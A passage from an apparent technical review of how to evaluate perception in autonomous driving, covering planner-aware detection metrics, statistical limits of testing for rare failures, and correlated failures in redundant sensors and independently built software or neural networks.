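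Philion and colleagues measure how far the errors change the plan. They trained a neural planner on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be at each moment over the next few seconds, in the form of a probability for every cell of a grid. They then run it twice, with the true objects and with the detected ones, and add up the differences between the two predictions:

PKL = Σ D( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) ), with D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

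The outer sum runs over future moments, x is the car's position, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PKL, short for planning KL-divergence, is zero for perfect detections and barely changes if the detector misses a car in a nearby car park. When PKL and the standard metrics gave different results for which scene contained the worse errors, people chose the same scene as PKL 79% of the time.

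*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. One detector had an mAP of 0.49 whether the car was stationary or moving slowly. Its PKL was 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.24 when it was moving slowly, presumably because a stationary car has far fewer decisions to get wrong.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a large change of plan is not always a costly one. A car that makes a wide detour around a ghost has changed its plan a lot and done little harm, while a slightly wrong swerve can hit something. They measure the cost directly, using the planner's own utility U(s, a), which rates safety, progress and comfort. Let p be the true scene, q the perceived one, and a* the best action in the true scene. For every other action a, they calculate how much the error reduces the planner's preference for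 a*:

Δ(a) = [ E_q U(s, a*) − E_q U(s, a) ] − [ E_p U(s, a*) − E_p U(s, a) ]

E is the average over the possible scenes, and the score is the lowest Δ(a) over all actions. In one of the paper's examples, a car is two metres wide and a cone stands two to three metres left of the car's centre line. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the car misses the cone and −10 if it hits it, and an emergency stop has a utility of −5. With correct perception, the planner rates driving on 5 higher than stopping. If perception places the cone two metres too far to the right, the planner predicts a collision and rates stopping 5 higher, so the score is −10. If the error is only one metre, the perceived cone is still clear of the car and the score is zero.

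Li and Yang also had ten drivers compare pairs of scenes on which the metrics differed. The drivers agreed with the new score over NDS 82% of the time and over PKL 61% of the time. This comparison measured opinions about severity and did not count crashes. During training, a detector's NDS tended to rise over all 15 rounds, but neither PKL nor Li and Yang's score improved much after the seventh.

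Such scores can underrate errors that make a collision worse without causing it. In another of Li and Yang's examples, a car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) needs about 30 metres to stop. The score rates missing an obstacle at 30 metres as worse than missing one at 20, because the car would have hit the nearer obstacle anyway. But if it had detected the obstacle at 20 metres, braking would still have cut the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h. Li and Yang also warn that the results hold only for the planner that produced them, so the detector must be scored again if the planner changes. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* removes this dependence by estimating the effort needed to avoid a collision without using a planner, but it doesn't account for what the real planner would do.

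### How well offline scores predict driving

The obvious way to check these metrics is to put detectors of different quality into the same car and count the crashes. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) did this in the CARLA simulator for *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight types of lidar detector, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and drove all 16 versions along 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres with the same tracker and planner. AP had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions, and NDS 0.91. Giving nearer objects more weight in AP raised its correlation to 0.955.

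The planner-based metrics did worse. The average distance between plans made from detected objects and plans made from true objects had a correlation of 0.77 with collisions. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL, but their result suggests that including a planner does not necessarily make a metric better at predicting crashes. Their correlations for AP and NDS may be inflated, since half of the detectors were only half-trained, and any sensible score correlates well with collisions when detectors vary widely in quality.

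A newer comparison, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports lower correlations between the standard scores and simulated collision rates, at 0.70 for mAP and 0.81 for NDS. The paper's own metric reaches 0.925. It averages NDS with a measure of whether the reported box covers the real object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The metric takes little computation and needs no planner, but so far the evidence for it comes from the team that designed it.

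Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested three published camera detectors on data from a new vehicle, before and after adapting them to its cameras. They connected each one to a rule-based planner and to a learned one, and ran 16-second simulated drives:

| Objects given to the planner | mAP | Successful drives, rule-based planner | Successful drives, learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
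| True objects | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| Detector A, as published | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Detector C, as published | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Detector B, as published | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Detector C, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |
| Detector B, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Detector A, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |

Across the six detector rows, mAP has a correlation of 0.95 with success for the rule-based planner and 0.80 for the learned one. Without the nearly blind detector in the second row, the correlations fall to 0.81 and 0.09. Six detectors are too few for a firm estimate, but the pattern fits the earlier doubt about half-trained detectors. A large difference in mAP can identify a bad detector, but a small one is little help in predicting which of two good detectors will lead to better driving. The learned planner did better with four of the detectors than with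 the true objects, so much of its failure had causes other than perception.

Errors that affect the plan are also rare. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared a planner's outputs at 1,440 recorded moments using three different inputs: the true objects, a low-compute detector's output and a better detector's output. Perception affected the planner's collision measure at only 24 of those moments. A score averaged over every object in every frame therefore consists almost entirely of cases that made no difference to that measure.

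Offline scores for planners have a similar weakness. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the overall score on one offline benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results across eight driving methods, but the score's collision component reached only 0.45. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found even weaker links between offline error and closed-loop driving than earlier studies had.

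### Testing with simulated perception errors

Engineers can also study the effect of errors by creating them, as Nascimento and colleagues did. A perception error model is a program that takes the true objects in a scene and returns a list of objects with the kinds of errors a particular detector makes. Engineers can use it to test a planner on many plausible errors without producing images or running the detector.

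Most earlier error models changed each object separately. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) processes the whole scene at once, so it can reproduce linked errors such as two reports of the same car. It starts from the true objects and 128 slots for possible ghosts, then draws random numbers that determine which objects disappear, which ghosts appear and how far each box is off. The researchers trained a version for each of three camera detectors.

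With the real output of one of these detectors, BEVFormer, a learned planner produced a path that hit something within three seconds in 3.20% of scenes. With the model's most typical errors, the figure was 3.36%, so the imitation was close by this measure. The researchers then searched for the errors most likely to cause a collision, keeping the random numbers within three standard deviations of their typical values, and the figure rose to 6.20%. The search shows that plausible errors can make this planner choose a path that leads to a collision, but not how often those errors would occur on the road, so the 6.20% cannot go into an error budget. The model also produces errors for only one moment at a time, whereas the most dangerous misses last for many frames.

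Testers should check how an error model affects the planner as well as how closely it fits the detector. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) describes error models that seemed to fit the same data about equally well but led to different planner performance.

Singh, Hari and colleagues, in *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, propose using created errors to set the requirements themselves:

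1. Choose a scenario that the car handles safely when it knows the true positions of everything.
2. Add an error to those positions at every time step, and run the scenario again.
3. Repeat this with many sequences of errors to find the boundary between those that leave the car safe and those that don't. They call this the safe contour.
4. Turn the contour into limits that a tester can check, such as a maximum localization error in each direction and the distances ahead, behind and to the side within which perception must find every object.

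The result is a separate requirement for each type of scenario, which can be stricter for a busy junction than for an empty road. The difficulty is the number of possible error combinations. A ten-second scenario at ten steps per second, with errors in the position and velocity of a single object, has 400 values to vary. Singh and colleagues suggest varying errors only for objects that the car could hit, and skipping the simulation of sensors to make each run 100 to 1,000 times faster. They report no experiments. Engineers who vary one error at a time to save effort will also miss crashes that happen only when two errors occur together.

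### The rule of three

However a team defines a failure, it has to observe enough driving to show that failures are rare. Suppose a component fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. One failure raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

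The same rule works for hours of driving if failures occur independently at a steady rate. Applied to some of the permitted rates from the error budgets, it gives:

| Permitted rate | Hours needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (deaths, target of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues) | 3 billion |
| 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (one-second misses at 25 to 50 metres, Yu and colleagues) | 511,000 |
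| 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour (misses clustered in risky scenes) | 67,000 |
| 1.56 × 10⁻³ per hour (one-second misses at 175 to 200 metres, Yu and colleagues) | 1,900 |

Ten million American drivers together drive three billion hours in a year, assuming 300 hours each, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do. They put the requirement at one billion hours, but a system that fails once per billion hours on average would be expected to fail only once in that time, and would have a 37% chance of not failing at all.

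To pass reliably, a component also has to fail much less often than the limit allows. If its true failure rate is half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. If its true rate is a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%. A team that plans for the minimum number of test hours should therefore expect to need more.

### Counting encounters instead of frames

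Successive frames show almost the same scene, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss her in the next. The 36,000 frames in an hour of driving at ten frames per second are therefore not independent trials.

Suppose a detector that runs at ten frames per second misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing her for a full second, or ten frames in a row, would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If each miss instead continues into the next frame with probability 0.9, that probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%, even though the miss rate per frame is still 1%.

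Persistence also reduces the amount of information in the data. For a sequence in which each frame depends only on the one before, the variance of the measured miss rate grows by a factor of

(1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

where λ is the probability of a miss after a miss, minus the probability of a miss after a detection. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the second probability must be about 0.001, so λ is 0.899 and the factor is about 19. The 36,000 frames are then worth about 1,900 independent ones. For a test without any misses, the penalty is a factor of ten, the average length of a run of misses, and the upper bound is 30/n instead of 3/n.

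Even this is optimistic if the cause of an error lasts for the whole encounter. A detector that can't recognise a pedestrian under a large umbrella may miss her throughout, however many frames the camera records. It is safer to count encounters, each of which begins when an object enters the zone where it matters and ends when it leaves. The tester decides in advance what counts as a failure, such as going a full second without detecting a pedestrian within 50 metres, and records one result for each encounter.

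To compare the result with a budget, the tester multiplies the failure rate per encounter by the number of encounters per hour. If a car meets 20 pedestrians an hour, 3,000 encounters without a failure show at most 0.02 failures per hour. Demonstrating a limit of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 1.3 million such encounters, or the 67,000 hours in the table. Counting encounters does not shorten the test, but it prevents a team from mistaking a few hours of video for a large sample.

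Encounters can be related too, for instance when the detector misses several people crossing together in the same fog. If each drive contains m encounters whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is nearly three for 20 encounters per drive and a correlation of 0.1. The nuScenes validation set has about 122,000 labelled objects from only 150 scenes of 20 seconds each. If failures depend on the street or the weather, the effective sample size is closer to 150, and a perfect result would show only that at most 2% of such scenes contain a failure. The same care is needed when counting the past errors that conformal prediction uses to set an error margin.

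### Wrong labels and unrepresentative data

A test can't measure an error rate much lower than the error rate of its labels. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and one label in 1,000 marks a pedestrian who isn't there. The measured miss rate will be about 11 in 10,000, and 10 of those 11 apparent misses will be label errors. People should therefore review every apparent failure before counting it.

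Overlooked objects are harder to deal with, because reviewing the apparent failures will not find them. If the labeller and the detector both overlook a pedestrian, the test records no error. This is likely to happen when both rely on the same sensor. In Li and Yang's tests, for example, the professional labellers and the detectors both used lidar scans. Having a second team label a sample from camera images can show how often this occurs.

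Zhu and colleagues used a check that took less work. Their recording came from a human driver who had no incidents, so whenever their scoring program flagged this driver for breaking a rule or hitting something, they looked for an error in the labels or the map.

The test data must also resemble the conditions in which the car will operate. One of the detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested reached an mAP of only 0.041 for detecting vehicles with a new set of five cameras, even though it was given the cameras' correct positions and angles. This was partly because the detector had learned to rely on the camera height and frame rate of its original vehicle. Correcting for these raised the mAP to 0.420 without retraining. A good test result on one vehicle is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another with different cameras.

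If the difference lies in known conditions, a tester can correct for it by measuring each condition separately and weighting the results by how often the car will meet it:

failure rate in service = Σ (share of encounters in the condition) × (failure rate in the condition)

Suppose a detector fails in one encounter in 10,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night. If 10% of the test encounters are at night, the measured failure rate is 1.9 in 10,000. If 40% of the car's encounters on the road are at night, the true rate will be 4.6 in 10,000. Weighting each condition's failure rate by its share of encounters on the road corrects for this difference, but each condition needs its own large sample, and the weighting can't correct for conditions that nobody listed.

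The car's own behaviour also changes the data. Putze and colleagues showed that how often a car meets a hazard can depend on its route planner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept recordings of human drivers for testing perception because they argue that any reasonable way of driving has only a minor effect on what the sensors see. Their argument is plausible for the appearance of other cars, but less so for hazard rates.

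### Retesting after an update

An old test result doesn't automatically apply to a retrained component, because its outputs may have changed on any input. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about planning software, where adding one line of code would require driving all the test miles again. Perception is easier to retest because a team can run the new version on old recordings, as long as the sensors are the same.

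Reusing a test set makes its results less reliable. Once engineers have looked at the failures and retrained the detector to remove them, the set no longer represents encounters that are new to the detector. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by chance. If a team tests 20 versions that are all slightly worse than the limit, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Teams can reduce both problems by developing on one set of recordings, keeping another for the final test, and replacing the final test set after a few uses.

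The team can also compare two versions directly by running both on the same encounters and examining every case that the old version handled and the new one did not. This can reveal a new weakness long before there is enough data to measure how often it causes errors.

### Using earlier evidence

Testing each update from scratch ignores what the team already knows, such as the previous version's long record. Bayesian inference is the standard way to include such knowledge. It begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and revises it using the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a rate as low as one failure per million hours, and the result may depend more on the prior than on the test.

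Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The team has to defend only one statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". The method then considers every prior that agrees with this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. To show that the rate is at most b, where b is larger than ε, the worst prior puts all of the team's confidence θ at exactly ε and the rest just above b. After t hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

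θ e^(−εt) / [ θ e^(−εt) + (1 − θ) e^(−bt) ]

For the limit of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, the rule of three requires 67,000 hours. If the team can justify 90% confidence that the true rate is ten times lower, about 18,000 hours are enough to reach 95% confidence in the limit. If it can justify only 50%, it needs about 73,000 hours, so the prior evidence does not reduce the amount of data needed.

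The saving therefore depends on how well the team can defend the 90%. For an updated detector, the argument might combine the previous version's record with evidence that the new one is no worse, but it must not reuse data from the test. If even one failure occurs, the worst prior becomes one that puts the team's 90% on a failure rate of exactly zero. The failure rules out that rate, so the method no longer guarantees any confidence. To avoid this, the team must also justify a lower limit on the failure rate.

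For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, even with the same 90% confidence that the rate is ten times lower, 830 million hours of driving without a failure are still needed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead propose building several perception systems that use different sensors and testing each on about 10⁵ hours. This works only if the systems rarely fail at the same time.

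## When components fail together

Redundant channels are components that do the same task in parallel, such as a camera detector and a lidar detector that both look for pedestrians. If the car brakes whenever either detector reports a pedestrian, it misses a pedestrian only when both detectors do. Suppose each detector dangerously misses a pedestrian 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. If the misses are independent, the probability that both detectors have one in the same hour is (3 × 10⁻⁵)², or about 10⁻⁹.

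Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. By the rule of three, a team needs 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour directly. Demonstrating 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for each detector takes only 100,000 failure-free hours, which 100 cars could drive in about four months at eight hours a day.

A car that brakes whenever either of its two detectors reports a person will also brake more often for people who aren't there. Designers who want to limit both false alarms and missed detections use three channels and a majority vote.

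### The joint-failure formula

Let p be the probability that a channel fails in one encounter, and let ρ be the correlation between the failures of two such channels. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. Rearranging the definition of correlation gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

Suppose two channels each fail with probability p = 0.001 per encounter. If their failures are independent, both fail in one encounter in a million. If the failures have a correlation ρ of only 0.01, both fail in about 11 encounters in a million, because when one channel fails, the other fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is about 0.011 instead of 0.001.

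The same small correlation does more damage as the channels get better:

| Each channel fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, ρ = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 101 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 334 |

When p is much smaller than ρ, the joint failure probability is close to ρp. A second channel then cuts failures by a factor of about 1/ρ, which is 100 here, and improving both channels doesn't raise that factor.

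Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, calculated how correlated failures affect the amount of test data needed. On their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a perception system is ten times safer than human drivers takes 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Two networks that fail independently would reduce this to 52 million frames, but two whose failures have a correlation of 0.01 would still need 37 billion.

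### The argument for approximate independence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their proposal to test several perception systems separately on a weaker condition than independence. They call two failures one-sided c-approximately independent if

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

With c = 1, the channels fail together no more often than independent ones would. With c = 10, they may do so ten times as often. The argument then runs as follows:

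1. Three subsystems, built separately on different technologies, each judge whether the current situation is dangerous. The car follows the majority.
2. The car misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Each subsystem does so with probability at most p, so any given pair does so with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, which gives at most 3cp².
3. The same reasoning applies to ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp².
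4. If c is small, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore requires about 10⁵ hours of data for each subsystem instead of 10⁹.

With c = 1, each subsystem may fail at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and demonstrating that rate takes about 230,000 hours. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that c is small is doubtful.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the physics of the sensors to defend the assumption that different sensors fail roughly independently. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to confuse cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they argue that the camera misses objects while the lidar reports ghosts, or objects that aren't there, because of particles in the air. Since the argument treats misses and ghosts separately, these errors would not count as joint failures. They add that two sensors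 are unlikely to cause a dangerous ghost in fog, because the affected sensor will already have made the car slow down.

But lidar also misses things in fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of how cameras, lidar and radar fail, reports that fog shortens lidar's range and makes its point cloud sparser. A pedestrian in fog can therefore be invisible to both sensors. The physical argument also leaves out non-physical causes, such as when a kind of pedestrian was rare in the training data for all three subsystems.

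Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not give a value for c, and treating it as a constant is misleading. By the joint-failure formula, two channels with the same p have

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

If ρ is 0.01 and p is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, c is nearly 800. The team could compensate by building better subsystems, but reducing p raises c further. The bound reaches 10⁻⁹ only when each subsystem fails fewer than 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which takes 180 million hours of testing to demonstrate. This is about one-seventeenth of the time a direct test needs, but still far more than 10⁵ hours.

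The correlation could fall as the channels improve, which would keep c down. It could also rise if engineers find the failures that affect only one channel first, because shared failures would then make up a growing part of those left.

A value of c also means little without the length of a trial. If two channels each fail 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour and share 1% of their failures, c is about 330 when each trial lasts an hour and over a million when each trial lasts a second.

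Measuring c still requires too much data. To meet the target, each pair of subsystems must miss a danger together less than 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, and the same limit applies to ghosts. Confirming this for one pair takes 18 billion hours of joint recordings, six times as long as testing the whole system directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for two channels by estimating ρ. If the tolerable joint failure probability is P, a direct test at 95% confidence needs about 3/P samples, while showing that the correlation is low enough takes about 2.7/P, even if the true correlation is zero.

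### Inputs that are hard for every version

Redundancy has worked well in hardware, where parts wear out physically and largely independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software doesn't automatically gain the same benefit, because it fails through design faults. Copies of one program contain the same faults, so engineers have different teams write different versions.

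Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model in 1985 that explains why even these versions fail together. Imagine all the versions of a component that competent teams might build. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those versions that would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure probability of a typical version. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both of their versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

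P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, so the versions fail together with probability greater than p², even though the teams worked independently.

Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, for example because of rain at night, and each version fails in one in ten hard encounters and in none of the easy ones. Then each version's failure probability p is 0.001, but the probability that two versions fail together is 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times higher than if their failures were independent. Adding a third version makes joint failure 10 times less likely, whereas it would make it 1,000 times less likely if failures were independent.

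In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions that teams build by different methods, A and B. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other, so each method has its own θ:

P(both fail) = p(A) × p(B) + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))

The covariance can be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. This is the theoretical argument for using different sensors. In the example above, suppose camera and lidar each have their own 1% of hard encounters. If these don't overlap, the two never fail together. If a tenth of the camera's hard encounters are also hard for the lidar, joint failures are ten times as frequent as under independence. The rate matches independence when one in a hundred of the camera's hard encounters is also hard for the lidar.

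### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that shared tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on the same million inputs and compared its outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

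Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 joint failures. The difference is 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

A version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures were independent, fewer than one shared failure would be expected. The correlation between their failures is only 0.59 because of the California version's additional failures. When two channels differ in quality, even a moderate correlation can therefore mean that the worse one never compensates for a failure of the better one.

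Redundancy was still worth having. On average, a single version failed on 702 inputs per million, while both versions in a pair failed on 13, a reduction by a factor of 54. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. In one case, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. This fault caused 231 failures in one version but only 37 in another, because its effects depended on the rest of the program. Every time the second version failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that compilers and tests may catch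 unique faults more easily than common ones. The second effect matters for c because it would make the correlation rise as testing removes faults.

The experiment covered small programs for one problem, mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warn against assuming that the figures apply elsewhere. A recent repeat produced an even larger excess in two of three programming languages. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write programs from the same specification. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, compares the results:

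| Authors of the programs | Versions that passed the first tests | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 13 | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 18 | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 17 | 6 | 424 |

The agents came from five vendors. All the versions ran on the same million inputs, so the nearly identical counts in the last column suggest that mostly the same inputs caused failures in every language, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. Changing the programming language seems to have added very little diversity.

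### Redundant neural networks

Learned components can share training data, labels and network designs as well as a specification. If two teams train their detectors on the same recordings, both detectors will have seen few examples of anything rare in those recordings, such as pedestrians with umbrellas. If the labellers worked from lidar scans, a camera detector and a lidar detector trained on those labels both learn to treat pedestrians missing from the scans as background. Teams also tend to choose from the same few published network designs.

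Gottschalk and colleagues measured the effect of some of these choices. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to sort photographs into ten classes such as cats and lorries. The two networks in a pair had the same or different training images, designs and methods of setting initial weights. The researchers repeated each combination ten times.

Pairs of networks trained on the same images had error correlations of 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on the photographs. Each letter network was wrong only 9% of the time, but when one got a letter wrong, the other also got it wrong about three times in four. Using different designs or different methods of setting the weights made almost no difference to the correlations, but training on separate images lowered them to 0.58 and 0.65.

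The lower correlation did not make the pairs safer, because the networks trained on separate images were also less accurate. They got 10% of the letters wrong instead of 9%, and 34% of the photographs instead of 28%. According to the joint-failure formula, the two networks were wrong together on about 6.5% of the letters whether or not they shared training images. On the photographs, separate images raised the joint error from about 22% to 26%. A drop in correlation alone therefore does not show that a system improved.

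The errors coincided most when the networks were confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 1 in the most confident groups and between about 0.2 and 0.5 in the least confident. Agreement between two confident networks is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Some of these shared errors may come from wrong labels, which would make two correct networks appear to fail together.

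The experiments show that training networks separately is not enough to justify assuming that they fail independently. These networks were tiny and made mistakes far more often than a car's detector can be allowed to, so the experiments don't give a correlation that engineers could use for a real vehicle.

### Weather, dirt and other common causes

A common cause is a condition that makes several components fail at once. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults. They add a fifth class, synergistic faults, for harmful combinations of the others. Many of the environmental faults affect more than one kind of sensor:

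| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, snow or ice | Scattered light, blocked view | Shorter range, fewer points | Weaker signal through a wet or icy cover |
| Fog | Less contrast | Shorter range, fewer points | Little effect |
| Dust or smoke in the air | Less contrast | False points | Clutter |
| Mud or dirt on the sensor | Blind spots | Blind spots | Weaker signal |
| Radio echoes from walls and barriers | None | None | Ghost objects |

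The review describes effects, such as radar usually suffering much less in bad weather than the other two sensors, but not how often they occur. An engineer can therefore use it as a checklist but can't take probabilities from it. Possenti and colleagues also released a set of 94 programs that add such faults to recorded sensor data at four levels of severity. To study joint failures, a team would have to apply the same condition to all the sensors at once, because testing each sensor separately, even with every fault on the list, would not show whether their failures are correlated.

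A common cause can also affect components that do different jobs. Werling and colleagues point out that rain impairs both detection and braking, so an analysis that treats the two as independent will underestimate the risk. Similarly, if a slippery road causes the steering control to fail and the car brakes to a halt as a backup, the road weakens the braking too. The union bound doesn't cover harm that comes from such combinations.

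Yu and colleagues describe two reliability analyses that explicitly include the correlation between sensors. In his thesis, Berk modelled the sensors as voters and calculated the error rate each could have from a limit of 10⁻⁹ misses and 10⁻⁹ ghosts per hour. Qiu and co-workers represented the correlation with a Markov model, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. They compared the error rates of four ways of combining the sensors, with and without correlation, and concluded that correlation matters for reliability analysis.

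Reliability engineers also use a simpler method, the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share β of each channel's failures affects all the channels. The joint failure probability is then roughly βp when p is small, so β plays the same role as ρ. According to Werling and colleagues, the difficulty is that such parameters must be estimated from failures that rarely happen.

### Estimating dependence by condition

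If engineers can name a common cause, they can measure each channel separately with and without it. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting the data in this way. If w(k) is the share of encounters in condition k, and the failures are independent within each condition, then

P(both fail) = Σ w(k) × p₁(k) × p₂(k)

Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, where the camera misses 5% of pedestrians and the lidar misses 2%. In clear air, each misses one in 10,000. Overall, the camera misses 6 in 10,000 and the lidar 3 in 10,000. Multiplying these overall rates gives a joint miss rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the rates within each condition, then adding the results weighted by how often each condition occurs, gives 10⁻⁵. This is 56 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the fog.

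Failures in fog are common enough to count, so this method needs much less data than a direct test. It also allows a partial check of the remaining assumption, that misses are independent within fog. If they are, 10,000 foggy encounters should contain about ten joint misses. Thirty would suggest another shared cause, such as dark clothing, and the team could split the data again.

In clear air the expected joint miss rate is 10⁻⁸, which the team can't check. This hardly matters in this example, because even a correlation of 0.01 in clear air would raise the total by only a tenth. It would matter a great deal for a target of 10⁻⁹, and the system's safety would again rest on an untested assumption. Gottschalk and colleagues still found correlated errors in every group after sorting images by the networks' uncertainty, which suggests that errors in clear air could be correlated too.

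The method depends on finding the right conditions. Werling and colleagues start with a list of factors from sensor experts and then vary those factors in test-track experiments. In an example with simulated data, they compare two ways of varying four factors that might affect how early a sensor detects a car partly blocking the lane. Changing one factor at a time took 100 runs and missed the effect of that car's angle, because the angle mattered only at high speed and those runs changed it only at low speed. Testing all 16 combinations six times each took 96 runs and showed the effect.

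They also advise keeping a factor that affects several channels, even if its effect on each is weak. An engineer who examines one sensor at a time would tend to discard it, though it may cause a large part of the joint failures.

A team can also find causes by examining the joint failures themselves. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers analyse how redundant parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. With learned channels, a team can collect the encounters that two or more channels failed, even minor ones, and add any shared features to the list of conditions.

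### Making channels fail differently

Engineers can also try to lower the correlation during training. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks together with a penalty that pushed each one away from the other's wrong answers. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation on handwritten letters from about 0.7 to about 0.5. It also raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by nearly one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 91% to about 72%.

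With five networks the gain was also small. A moderate penalty raised the share of letters that at least one network got right from 96% under ordinary training to 97%. If the networks' errors had been independent, the figure would have been almost 100%. The penalty also lowered the share that at least three networks got right from 92% to 90%, so it would have harmed a system that relies on a majority.

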